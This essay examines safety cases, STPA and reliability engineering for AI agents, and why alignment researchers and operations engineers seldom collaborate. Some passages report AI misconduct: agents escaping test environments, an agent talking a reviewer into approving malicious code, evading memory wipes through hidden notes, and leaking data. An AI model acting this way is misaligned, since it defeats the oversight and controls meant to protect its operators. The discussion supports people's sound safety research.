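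### Safety cases, from reactors to AI models

A safety case starts with a broad claim, for example that a reactor is safe to run at a particular site, and breaks it into smaller claims until there is evidence to support each one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Regulations of 1992 required safety cases for British offshore oil and gas installations, and the method has spread to aviation, cars, hospitals and high-rise buildings. The method suits regulators who set a goal and leave each operator to argue that its plant meets it.

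AI researchers took up safety cases in 2024. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al.) and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl et al.) both gave the method's use in older industries as a reason to try it. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases the same year. Its researchers have since published templates, including one for arguing that a model lacks the capability to increase the risk of cyberattacks.

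Some laboratories have adopted this idea in their policies. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would write a safety case for any model with certain dangerous capabilities, and that an internal governance body would have to approve the case before the model's general release. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not lead to various kinds of catastrophe. This approach replaces much of an earlier system of fixed safety levels, because Anthropic found it could not specify in advance which tests and safeguards would be enough.

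A nuclear operator has to convince a regulator, but at both AI companies the decision is internal. Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether its published risk reports are adequate. Anthropic's policy requires outside review in only a few situations, such as when a report covers models that could automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument and thinks third parties should eventually judge. It also says it cannot commit to unilaterally following its industry-wide recommendations.

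### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but omitted much of the method. Their main complaint is that many AI safety cases begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing alarming. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and they keep revising it until the system is scrapped. The case for an airliner's safety rests on careful decisions throughout its development as well as on test flights without a crash. For AI, the case might include developers' reasons for removing some material on biological weapons from the training data, or for rejecting a more powerful design whose reasoning would be harder to read.

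They also found claims that cite evidence without arguing that the evidence supports them. In the cyberattack template, one such claim is that the system poses no risk of a new kind of attack. Suppose the evidence is that a model failed all 200 hacking tasks in a test. The developer still has to argue that the tasks were hard enough, that the model used its full ability, and that an attacker could not get better results from it with better tools. Any of these could be false even if the test results are accurate.

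The third complaint is that AI researchers have misread the safety literature. Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing safety cases alongside "risk cases", which set out why a system may be dangerous, and the *International AI Safety Report* repeated the suggestion. Feakins and colleagues say that people in the safety field meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. This objection is weaker than the other two, because having one team argue against another may be useful for AI whatever the ministry decided about military equipment.

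The critique is persuasive because AI researchers justify safety cases by their history in dangerous industries, and if the AI version leaves out the practices behind that history, the history is no longer a reason to trust it. The history is also mixed. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and was lost over Afghanistan. The official review three years later found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", meaning that the document confirms what everybody already wanted to believe.

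### What AI researchers could answer

Clymer's and Buhl's teams do not appear to have replied to the critique, which came out in March 2026, but they have some good answers. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, whereas aircraft designers can calculate roughly what a wing will do before it is built. A safety case written before training could therefore include little about the model's abilities. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's numerical methods will probably work poorly on such uncertain systems. They also acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss the whole life cycle, though briefly. Google DeepMind says it will keep updating its safety cases after release, so its stated procedure is closer to the traditional one than much of the research is.

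Developers can still record their decisions as they go. Even if a company doesn't know what a model will be able to do, it knows what data it is about to use, who can stop the training run and what would make them stop it.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, has a more basic objection. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. People who have to argue that a system is safe may well start looking for reasons to believe it. The York team replies that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, so Greenblatt's objection is to paper safety. That is true in principle, but the Nimrod case shows that even an experienced industry can produce paper safety.

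The York team's own example is a diagram of a safety case that covers the dangers of a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals and of one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. The evidence comes from published research rather than a real model's records, so the diagram shows what a fuller safety case would look like but not whether a company could complete one.

The team also recommends the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The team suggests that this principle helps with the problem that the severity of human extinction might seem infinite. It is hard to see how, because if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth any cost, and the operator never reaches the point at which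 it may stop. The principle works only if somebody puts a finite value on the harm and estimates how much each safeguard reduces the risk.

### STPA on a customer database

A safety case is only as good as the list of dangers it covers, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to produce that list. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control, which can happen even when every part works. Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent tidy up its customer database by correcting addresses, merging duplicate accounts and deleting unused ones.

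The analysts first list the losses the shop wants to avoid, such as customers losing money or strangers seeing customers' private details. They then look for hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. One hazard is that the database lacks a record the shop still needs. The loss may come only weeks later, when the customer asks for a refund, so the shop has time to notice the gap and restore the record.

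Next they draw the control structure, which shows what each part controls and what feedback it receives. An engineer sets the agent's permissions and can stop it, the agent sends commands to the database, and the database reports whether each command worked. The agent also sends the engineer a daily summary.

The analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA lists four possibilities, shown here for the command to delete an account. They reverse each unsafe action to get a constraint the system must satisfy.

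| Type of unsafe action | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The command is missing | A customer has a legal right to erasure, but the agent leaves the account in place | The agent must delete the account before the legal deadline |
| The command does harm | The agent deletes the account of a customer who is waiting for a refund | The agent must not delete an account with an open order or refund |
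| The timing or order is wrong | The agent deletes a duplicate account before copying its orders to the main one | The agent must confirm the copy before deleting the duplicate |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent keeps deleting accounts after the engineer cancels the job | Deletion must stop as soon as the engineer cancels the job |

Finally, they ask why each unsafe action might happen. For example, the agent may have a rule that an account is unused if nobody has logged in for three years, but some customers order by phone and never log in. The agent follows its rule, the database carries out every command, and the daily summary shows success. A table of broken parts could easily miss this, because every part is working as designed.

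The shop could judge activity by orders instead of logins, and hold each deletion for 30 days while a person checks it. It should also set the database to block deletion of accounts with open orders, since an instruction alone did not stop Replit's agent.

### Google's operations engineers try STPA

In 2021 Google had an outage much like the one in this example. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024), a USENIX article, describes a program that cut a service's allowance of computing resources when the service seemed not to need all of it. For one critical service, the program received a usage figure that was far too low and calculated a new allowance exactly as designed. Google delayed such cuts for several weeks so that somebody could object, but the system sent no warning of this one, and the cut caused a significant outage when it took effect.

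Engineers had worked hard on the calculation but much less on its inputs. Falzone and Sloss report that STPA repeatedly reveals this imbalance. They also say that error budgets are no longer enough for Google, because the budget for losses such as a privacy breach is zero. This is close to Byrnes's worry about tasks that must succeed the first time, although the company survives a privacy breach and can learn from it.

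According to the article, Google's engineers have found hundreds of dangerous scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems and fixed problems before they caused outages. Each analysis took some weeks of an engineer's time. But the article doesn't give outage rates from before and after, and some of the scenarios might never have happened. Google is still interested in the method, and one of its reliability engineers helped run a session at a workshop in March 2026. For that session, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*) asked participants to read a primer on being on call and draw the control structure it describes.

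### Mylius's analysis of an AI company's agent

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the same steps to an imaginary AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent can run experiments, browse the web, and read and change the company's code. Mylius analyzed one of the 18 hazards in the threat model, in which the agent sends confidential data to outsiders, then chose four unsafe actions and worked out how each could happen.

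In one scenario, staff detect an attempt to steal data but delay the shutdown because managers want an urgent project finished. In another, the agent talks a human reviewer into approving malicious code. The company also wipes the agent's memory between tasks, but the agent could get around this by leaving small notes for itself in ordinary files. The wipe could also fail because of a software bug that nobody checks for, which is the only one of these problems that involves a broken part in the usual sense.

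Two of these scenarios resemble what happened at OpenAI a year later, when staff let a test run continue after an alert and agents left one another notes on an internal service. The match is imperfect because the responders seem to have misjudged what they saw, and there is no public evidence that commercial pressure caused the delay. Any long enough list of scenarios will also eventually match some event. Still, Mylius published these before the incident, which makes them better evidence of foresight than anything people have said since.

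The analysis doesn't show that STPA finds more than other methods would. Mylius compared its results with an earlier safety analysis that was never meant to be complete, and acknowledges that other systematic methods might produce similar results. No second team spent the same number of hours brainstorming about the same agent for comparison. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) also adapted STPA to cover the development of an AI system as well as its operation, and they too concluded that it can reveal sources of harm.

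Mylius considers objections companies might raise, including that STPA is slow, expensive and subjective. On cost, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google judged that finding the same defects earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, but the pilot suggests that a trial would be cheap for a frontier laboratory.

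Mylius replies to the concern about subjectivity that expert judgement may be the best option when there is little data and the possible harm is severe. That is fair for finding hazards, but it doesn't help a company decide which of several hundred scenarios to deal with first, where judgements of likelihood would matter a great deal.

Mylius also complained that the leading companies' frameworks described workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way to identify hazards. Later in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said its risk assessments include "systematic risk identification", so the complaint may no longer apply to every company.

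### Whether a model can be safe by itself

Specialists in these methods also object to how AI researchers use the word "safety". Dobbe (2025), a researcher at Delft University of Technology, responded to the first *International AI Safety Report* in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. Dobbe welcomed the report's passage on system safety but argued that the rest of the report mostly treats safety as making a model's outputs reliable.

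Like Cook, Dobbe regards safety as a property of the whole system. An accurate face recognition system can help someone persecute a minority. Flying remains safe even though pilots' weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that simpler, specialised systems would often be better where lives are at stake. Specialised systems are easier to analyse, but the example of the pilots counts against the first claim. If a safe system can contain an unreliable weather forecast, it can presumably contain a general-purpose model too, provided that engineers limit what the model can do. The shop's database agent may have many other abilities, but they hardly matter if it is only allowed to propose deletions for a person to approve.

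Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, relates alignment to the distinction engineers draw between system requirements, which describe what a system should do, and safety requirements, which limit the harm it may cause while doing it. For example, a self-driving car might have a system requirement to get into the correct lane before a turn, and a safety requirement not to cross into another lane if this would force other drivers to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply.

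Khlaaf places aligning an AI with what people want under the first kind of requirement. A company that equates alignment with safety can declare its work finished once the system does what its developers intended, even if what they intended harms someone else. Even good intentions can have harmful side effects, so an aligned system still needs a risk assessment.

This correction is useful, but alignment still matters for safety. A misaligned AI might work against the measures that enforce the safety requirements, whereas a car that changes lanes badly doesn't disable its own brakes. Everything else would then depend on meeting the system requirement. Khlaaf's distinction is therefore most helpful for systems that, unlike OpenAI's agents, leave their safeguards alone.

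Khlaaf also wants developers to state the conditions in which an AI system should work, as makers of self-driving cars do. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design, not "vehicles" in general, so it makes little sense to ask whether a general-purpose model is safe for every task. The paper mentions site reliability engineering only once, to say that nobody can quantify the failures of AI models as that field does for ordinary software.

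### Reliability engineering for AI

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), reliability professors in the United States and Hong Kong, are more optimistic about numbers. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, they argue that most of their field's methods carry over to AI if engineers reinterpret a few terms. Engineers normally stress a product by heating or shaking it, but they would stress an AI agent by rewording its instructions, breaking its tools or planting misleading web pages. A repair might mean retraining the model or removing a permission. If the shop replaces the model behind its database agent, the old test results may no longer apply.

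They sort failures into four levels:

- **Technical components.** The model misreads a date, or a tool stops responding.
- **The operating loop.** The agent skips a check, trusts an outdated note or keeps retrying.
- **The agent's conduct.** The agent does something it has no authority to do, such as deleting accounts outside its assigned list.
- **Networks and governance.** A second agent built on the same model approves the deletion, and nobody is responsible for checking either of them.

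One incident can involve all four levels. Pan, Hong and Xie point out that in the recent cybersecurity tests that went wrong, agents found a route out of the test environment, carried on past its boundary, affected real systems and exposed weak oversight. The levels are useful because each suggests a different repair. For example, a more accurate model might fix the misread date but would not fix the lack of a supervisor.

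The three professors also adapt FMEA, the safety engineer's table of possible failures. This is their row for unsafe actions, in slightly plainer words.

| Failure mode | Levels | Typical causes | Warning signs | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | Operating loop and conduct | Unclear instructions, too many permissions, wrong target, no way to undo | Actions outside the task, access to credentials, attempts at destructive commands | Least privilege, an independent check on each action, human confirmation, rollback |

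Nearly everything in the last column is routine for an operations engineer. The row would also have been a good checklist for Replit.

Khlaaf, however, had argued in 2023 that FMEA is unsuitable for AI. Engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts wear out at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of its design, and fails again whenever the same conditions return. FMEA also examines one part at a time, so it can overlook dangers that arise from how parts interact.

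The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Pan, Hong and Xie include failures between agents and their table contains no failure rates. The table uses FMEA's layout more than its arithmetic, so Khlaaf's first objection barely applies to it. But without failure rates, an engineer can't use the table to work out which failure is most likely. The table also has no column for effects, although deleting one test record has very different effects from deleting every customer's record.

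### Why a count of failures is not a rate

Pan, Hong and Xie use self-driving cars to show why engineers need to know the exposure behind a count of failures. Four companies tested the cars on public roads in California from December 2017 to November 2019. They had to report the miles they drove and their disengagements, which are occasions when a car left autonomous mode. The last column here is the number of events divided by the rate.

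| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Approximate miles driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.7 million |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.3 million |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 190,000 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 98,000 |

Waymo had nearly four times as many disengagements as Zoox, but its rate was only about a seventh of Zoox's, so ranking the companies by count alone would put them in the wrong order.

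Disengagement rates can also mislead. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month, or more than half in a year. Waymo's appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but its disengagements were more unevenly spread over time than independent events would be. After Pan, Hong and Xie allowed for this, they could not distinguish Waymo's trend from no change. The rates also count disengagements, not crashes. A company could lower its rate by driving on easier roads, and the count excludes cases where the car does something dangerous and the driver fails to react.

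Anyone measuring an AI agent's error rate first has to choose a unit of exposure, such as tasks or tool calls. Suppose an old agent wrongly deletes 20 records in 10,000 tasks and makes 10 tool calls per task. Its replacement wrongly deletes 30 records in the same number of tasks but makes 50 calls per task. The new agent is 50% worse per task, but it looks more than three times as good per call because its rate has fallen from 0.2 to 0.06 wrong deletions per thousand calls. The shop's customers would probably care about the rate per task.

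A clean record needs a denominator as well. If an agent makes *n* independent calls without a wrong deletion, the highest failure rate *p* that is still consistent with this at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 calls without a failure, the true failure rate could still be one in a thousand. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the shop would need about three million calls without a failure, all with the same model, tools and permissions. AI companies replace their models every few months, so they may struggle to collect that much evidence about one model before replacing it.

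The cost of rare but severe failures is even harder to estimate. If 999 in every 1,000 unsafe actions cost $100 each and the remaining one costs $10 million, the average cost is about $10,100, nearly all of it from the one disaster. A company that had recorded 300 unsafe actions would have a 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74% chance of not having seen a disaster yet, in which case it would estimate the average cost at $100.

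AI agents have no equivalent of the California records. Pan, Hong and Xie want a shared collection that links each failure to how much the agent was used, its software version and its permissions. They consider existing incident registries useful for finding similar cases but not for estimating rates. Until better records exist, they describe their recommended controls as sound practice whose effect in the field nobody has measured.

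### No trial has yet shown less harm

None of these trials has shown a reduction in harm from frontier AI. Mylius and the York team worked on paper, and the laboratories have published rules without showing their effect. Google's operations engineers come closest because they changed running systems in response to STPA findings, but those systems were not frontier models. OpenAI's early experiments after the attack on Hugging Face showed that safeguards can make agents much less likely to compromise infrastructure, but the experiments did not test a method for deciding which safeguards a system needs.

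Hardly anyone has tested these methods on frontier AI, so the lack of results is not evidence that they fail. To test them without waiting for accidents, a laboratory could plant twenty known weaknesses in a copy of its agent system, have one team use STPA and another hold the usual workshop, allow both the same number of hours, and count the weaknesses each team finds. Mylius proposes a simpler trial, in which one or two people analyse a real system and compare their list of hazards with the company's existing one. Both trials would measure how well people find hazards, but they could not show that the chance of a catastrophe had fallen, since there would be no rate of catastrophes to compare.

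The choice of people would matter as much as the choice of method. Apart from the Google engineers, the people who wrote these works specialise mainly in safety, reliability statistics, law or AI governance. They know how to draw a control structure but may not know how a particular laboratory works. An outsider analysing OpenAI's test runs in early 2026 would probably have drawn an arrow from the alarm to the person on call, and another from there to the stop button. Someone who had worked those shifts might have added that people easily dismiss an alert during a hacking test.

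## Why the two groups rarely meet, and who has tried to connect them

People who have worked on-call shifts at AI companies could supply details like that one, but few of them seem to write about catastrophic risk. Nobody appears to have asked a good sample of engineers or researchers why. Several explanations are plausible, and because they predict different things, the existing evidence can at least show where each falls short.

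### Whether researchers judged the knowledge irrelevant

Alignment researchers who had examined operations engineering and rejected it should be able to say what it involves and why it would fail. Byrnes explained this for the high-reliability engineering he saw at his old firm, and the safety engineer who posted on the EA Forum met similar scepticism at AI organisations. But some computer scientists have long welcomed ideas from dangerous industries. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) argued that when the risks are high, an AI system and the people who use it must together work as a high-reliability organization.

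Researchers may have looked to other fields first, and they had a good reason to. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that a 99.9% success rate might be excellent in most AI research, but that in alignment the other 0.1% could include an existential catastrophe. Navaie therefore draws on aviation, medicine, nuclear power and high-assurance computer security, where engineers must produce strong evidence of safety before a system goes into use. By contrast, engineers who run a web service with a 99.9% target expect it to fail occasionally.

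A researcher who knows operations engineering only through its error budgets, which allow a set amount of failure, could reasonably decide that it is the wrong field to consult. That would explain why official reports on AI mention reactors and aircraft but not websites. The decision would be a mistake, because operations engineers also use least privilege and isolation, which can limit the damage from even a rare failure. But there is no direct evidence that researchers reasoned this way, and many may never have considered consulting the field.

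The sociologist Brian Wynne studied a case in which experts overlooked what local people knew. In 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto hill farms in Cumbria, in north-west England. The British government banned farmers there from moving or slaughtering their sheep. Its scientists expected the problem to pass in about three weeks, an estimate they based on clay soils, which trap caesium. But the Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soils, where grass keeps absorbing it, and restrictions on some farms lasted until 2012.

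Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that officials had ignored much of what the farmers knew about sheep and hills. In one trial, scientists tested whether spreading a mineral on the ground reduced contamination, using sheep kept in fenced plots. The farmers warned that hill sheep do badly when penned in. The scientists later abandoned the trial for much the same reason, without crediting the farmers.

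The scientists had a reasonable general model that failed on a local detail, and an outsider's diagram of an AI company's alarms could fail in the same way. But the farmers knew the hills and sheep in question, whereas operations engineers know today's software, and nobody has experience with AI that could take over. The farmers also had little power over the officials, while many operations engineers work for the same companies as the researchers and could, in principle, talk to them.

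### Where each group publishes

Practitioners mostly give talks and write blogs and post-mortems. These formats are probably not what keeps alignment researchers from engaging with their work, since alignment researchers also read informal writing in their own field. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many alignment researchers find conferences and journals too slow, and share their work as preprints or on LessWrong. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the field, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the field's faults.

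Both groups rely on informal writing, but they publish it in different places. A talk at SREcon reaches people who follow that conference. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer must earn the trust of existing members, and the moderators say a job in alignment is not enough. Engineers commented when Byrnes wrote about their subject on LessWrong, but presumably they were already reading the site.

Even work in the right format can go unread. Language-processing researchers, who publish at the large conferences, have complained to Transformer and elsewhere that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, often "reinvent" existing methods. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave three main reasons for not publishing at machine-learning venues, including "All the people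 I want to talk to are already working with me."

If alignment researchers also overlook other AI researchers, their neglect of operations engineers may have little to do with operations. Navaie's pilot study offers faint evidence that they do. None of the ten alignment papers it examined cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break the paper's central claim. But Navaie coded the papers alone, and with so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Because the pilot included no ordinary machine-learning papers, it also can't show that alignment researchers check one another's work less than other machine-learning researchers do.

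### Funding, fellowships and hiring

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of how people enter AI safety. It treats the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and examines how four activities sustain it: online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

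Their opening example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group and reads *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI. The student takes a job building language models and spends free time reading safety papers on the same community's forums. An operations engineer can have a full career without encountering any of these. The engineer might start on a help desk, move to a team that runs payment servers, and learn mainly from outages and older colleagues.

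If Ahmed and colleagues are right, most people in the field should say that its own institutions drew them in. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports the results of a 2023 Coefficient Giving survey that asked about this. Respondents named the four biggest influences on their careers without seeing a list, and 60% mentioned at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding. University groups came up in 25% of responses and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 20%. Coefficient Giving was in effect measuring its own success, and people outside its network may have been less likely to receive the survey.

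According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025, largely because organisations set out to recruit and train them. A field that grows through recruitment is likely to resemble the places it recruits from, which have more often been universities than operations teams.

Ahmed and colleagues did not set out to study people outside the community, so they cannot show that anybody kept engineers out. They also take a critical view of the field, and the bibliography dblp lists their paper in a special issue called "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power". Their second project, which Ahmed described in a talk at Princeton, may be more relevant. It is continuing research into the work practices of people in alignment, and it could show whose knowledge they use.

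Interviews about hiring give a more mixed picture. MATS Research, which trains alignment researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Many organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they wanted staff who could work independently from the start. They most trusted recommendations from people they already knew. An engineer with fifteen years at a bank may have excellent references, but probably none from anyone an alignment team would know.

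Yet the same interviews show that AI companies want practitioners. At frontier companies, putting a safety measure into a live product is a separate job from researching it. That job requires senior software engineers, who must reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies mostly fill these jobs from their existing engineering staff. Hiring may therefore keep practitioners out of research even though the companies employ them.

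*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people who led organisations or worked on recruitment. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions that tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. Three organisations had trouble interpreting experience from outside the field.

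Hiring was also difficult for the organisations. One received 670 applications for a single position, and another found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Most of the applicants came to the interviewers through an earlier article on the same problem, so people with frustrating experiences were probably more likely to take part. The applicants' backgrounds included technology, law, government and healthcare, and the article based on the interviews does not report separately on engineers who run software.

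### What companies keep confidential

Operations engineers at AI companies may know a great deal that they cannot publish. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies have their models' usage logs, safety incident reports and internal test results. University partners typically need a company's approval before they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. People then avoided some projects because they expected trouble getting permission to publish.

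Secrecy doesn't seem to be the main cause, because even public knowledge mostly doesn't circulate freely. Google's book on site reliability engineering has been available since 2016, and anyone can read the SEC's account of Knight Capital. The problem also occurs inside the companies, where staff can see the data. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert and the agents' message board and still let the test run continue.

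Confidentiality is a good explanation for the lack of public failure rates for AI agents, since outsiders cannot calculate them without the logs, but it does little to explain why researchers seldom cite methods that engineers published years ago.

### Practitioners' own doubts

Some of the distance comes from the engineers. Todd Underwood, who led reliability at Anthropic at the time, said in the 2025 Google podcast episode *The One With AI and Todd Underwood* that most reliability engineers are sceptical about AI. He listed beliefs common among them, such as that AI is a bubble and that language models are only a fancy kind of compression.

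Underwood compared this attitude to homeopathy. Nobody worries that a homeopathic remedy will hurt them, because it does nothing, and people who think AI is useless likewise have no reason to fear it. Those who see it improving quickly tend to expect both large benefits and large harms. If he is right, engineers should become more concerned as AI becomes more useful to them. His one example was Charity Majors of the software company Honeycomb, who had been "notably AI-cranky" but was coming round to the view that AI was useful. That doesn't show that she had begun to worry about catastrophe.

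Scepticism cannot fully explain why practitioners rarely join the debate either. In Field's survey, people in industry were hardly more likely than academics to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but academics still write many of the papers, perhaps because that is part of their job.

Underwood thinks the quality of the model's results is the only target that makes sense for an AI service, but he described engineers who run such services and regard model quality as somebody else's problem. If a bank's fraud detector responds quickly but flags every payment as fraud, no payments go through, so the system might as well be down.

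Underwood was more sympathetic to engineers who leave the study of dangerous capabilities to specialists. A colleague of his, a researcher with a PhD, had spent four weeks showing that an AI model could break into a computer network from start to finish. Underwood said an engineer was not going to do that on a Tuesday before going on call at noon.

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that doubts about the accuracy of nuclear missiles varied with people's distance from the technical work. Engineers who worked on the guidance systems knew their weaknesses and were fairly uncertain how accurate the missiles would be in a war. People who depended on the missiles but had no part in measuring their accuracy were more confident. Opponents of the missiles and supporters of rival weapons doubted them most. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty among the second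 group the "certainty trough".

Applied to AI, the trough predicts that the most confident people will be managers and customers who rely on a model but neither build nor test it. The theory explains little about Underwood's sceptical engineers because they could fit on either side of the trough. They are close to the work in that they deal with the outages, but far from it in that they don't train the models.

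A larger problem is that MacKenzie studied doubts about whether a weapon would work, whereas people in the debate about advanced AI often fear a catastrophe because they are confident that the technology will work. An operations engineer may doubt that an agent can finish a task, while an alignment researcher doubts that anyone could control an agent that can. Researchers would have to draw a separate curve for each question, and no survey appears to have collected the data.

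### Different words and the same words

The two groups also lack a common language, and the words they share can confuse them as much as unfamiliar ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the plain meaning of "AI safety", reducing harm from AI, conflicts with how people in the field often use the term. In job advertisements from AI safety organisations, "operations" usually means running the organisation, including its finances and events, so an engineer who searches for the term could easily find administrative jobs instead of technical ones. Four applicants in *New talent is coming to AI safety* complained that the terms in job descriptions did not match those in their own industries.

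Translating between the two groups' vocabularies would help them find where they disagree, but it would not resolve most of the disagreement. A safety engineer can recognise specification gaming, for example, as a case of incomplete requirements. Byrnes, however, had worked among engineers and understood their terms, and still thought that much of what they do would not carry over to advanced AI.

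### Underwood's move from Google to Anthropic

Underwood himself is the clearest example of someone who crossed from one group towards the other. He had worked on machine learning reliability since about 2009. At Google he founded the site reliability teams for machine learning, and he later led planning of its computing capacity across Google's parent company, Alphabet. He left in 2023, worked briefly on the reliability of OpenAI's research systems, and then joined Anthropic. He also co-wrote *Reliable Machine Learning* (2022), which applies site reliability engineering to AI systems.

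He brought practical rules with him. If a new model gives bad results right after launch, he blames the model and expects its developer to withdraw it. If five models that nobody has touched for weeks all start giving bad results at once, he looks for a fault in the systems they share, which an operations engineer would recognise as a search for a common cause.

Underwood's account of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is more revealing about risk decisions. Before he joined, he had assumed that such a document was a way for a security department to market itself. When he asked Jason Clinton, the chief information security officer, how security worked, Clinton told him that the company simply did what the policy described. A favourable report from an employee on a public podcast is weak evidence that the policy works. The account also suggests that Underwood learned the policy as a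 new employee and did not help write it.

Steve McGhee, one of the hosts, asked whether there was a "big red button" in case AI turned out badly for the world. Underwood described how carefully Anthropic releases new models. McGhee also recalled that reliability engineers traditionally stood up for users by objecting to bad launches, and wondered whether they still could. Underwood thought reliability engineers could no longer catch the dangers alone, since a model may harm only a few people in unusual circumstances. He said a company also needs researchers, specialists in misuse and people who attack its own models.

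A few months later he gave a talk at SREcon, *SRE for AI and AI for SRE* (Underwood, 2025). According to the published summary, it would cover the difficulties of training and serving large models and the use of AI in operations work. The summary does not mention catastrophic risk. That is unsurprising for a talk to reliability engineers, but it means the person best placed to connect the two subjects spoke mainly about keeping systems running.

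### Google's podcast on AI safety

The same Google podcast brought the subject directly to operations engineers in *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, an episode with a product manager and a technical lead who work on the safety of Gemini models. When a host asked what they meant by "safe", McGhee suggested, "It does not cause fires." Barnes explained that the word covers both ordinary content rules and "frontier safety", which deals with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

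Much of the conversation was about repairing models that misbehave. Rolling back is not always the best response, so Ferreira described several others. Engineers can block the exact wording of a harmful request very quickly, but a slightly different wording gets through. Retraining part of the model is more thorough but takes weeks. Other methods fall between these two, needing a few hours of training and a few more to deploy, but he could not describe them in detail because they belong to Google DeepMind.

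Barnes suggested that operations engineers could write a small set of tests for the worst failures and run them before every release. They could insist on seeing everything a model receives, since instructions from several teams may contradict one another. They could also track how often a safety filter blocks something. If the rate jumps from 5% to 10%, something has probably changed.

That last method is better at finding common problems than rare ones. Suppose a filter normally blocks 5% of a million requests a day, or 50,000. Chance alone would typically move that number by about

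√(1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 218.

An increase to 100,000 would be obvious, but nobody would notice ten extra requests for help with a biological weapon. Engineers would need a separate count for these requests, and someone who understands the danger would have to tell them what to count.

Ferreira also described a divide within Google. About two years earlier, one team handled the current model's problems while another did long-term research on frontier safety. The two teams now work together because the next model may arrive in six months, which leaves no time for two years of research. Both teams were already in the same company, which again suggests that secrecy was not the main thing keeping such people apart.

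The guests wanted this cooperation to spread. Barnes said someone just trying to release a good product could hardly follow the long list of risks that people discuss online, and hoped that engineers and safety specialists would develop a shared vocabulary. Some of this exchange is already happening, since Ferreira brought up a LessWrong post he had recently read. But neither guest is an operations engineer, and the episode is mostly about ordinary content safety. It shows that the two groups can have a useful conversation, but it doesn't show that the conversation has changed a decision about a dangerous model.

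### Murphy's talk to the profession

Murphy took the wider debate to SREcon in October 2025. He asked whether AI could take over a reliability engineer's whole job, and said that in the meantime he expected more code, more unusual failures, fewer staff and less demand for beginners. He also worried about lost skills, and asked whether people could safely leave those skills to machines, as they do with long division, or would need to keep them, as with surgery.

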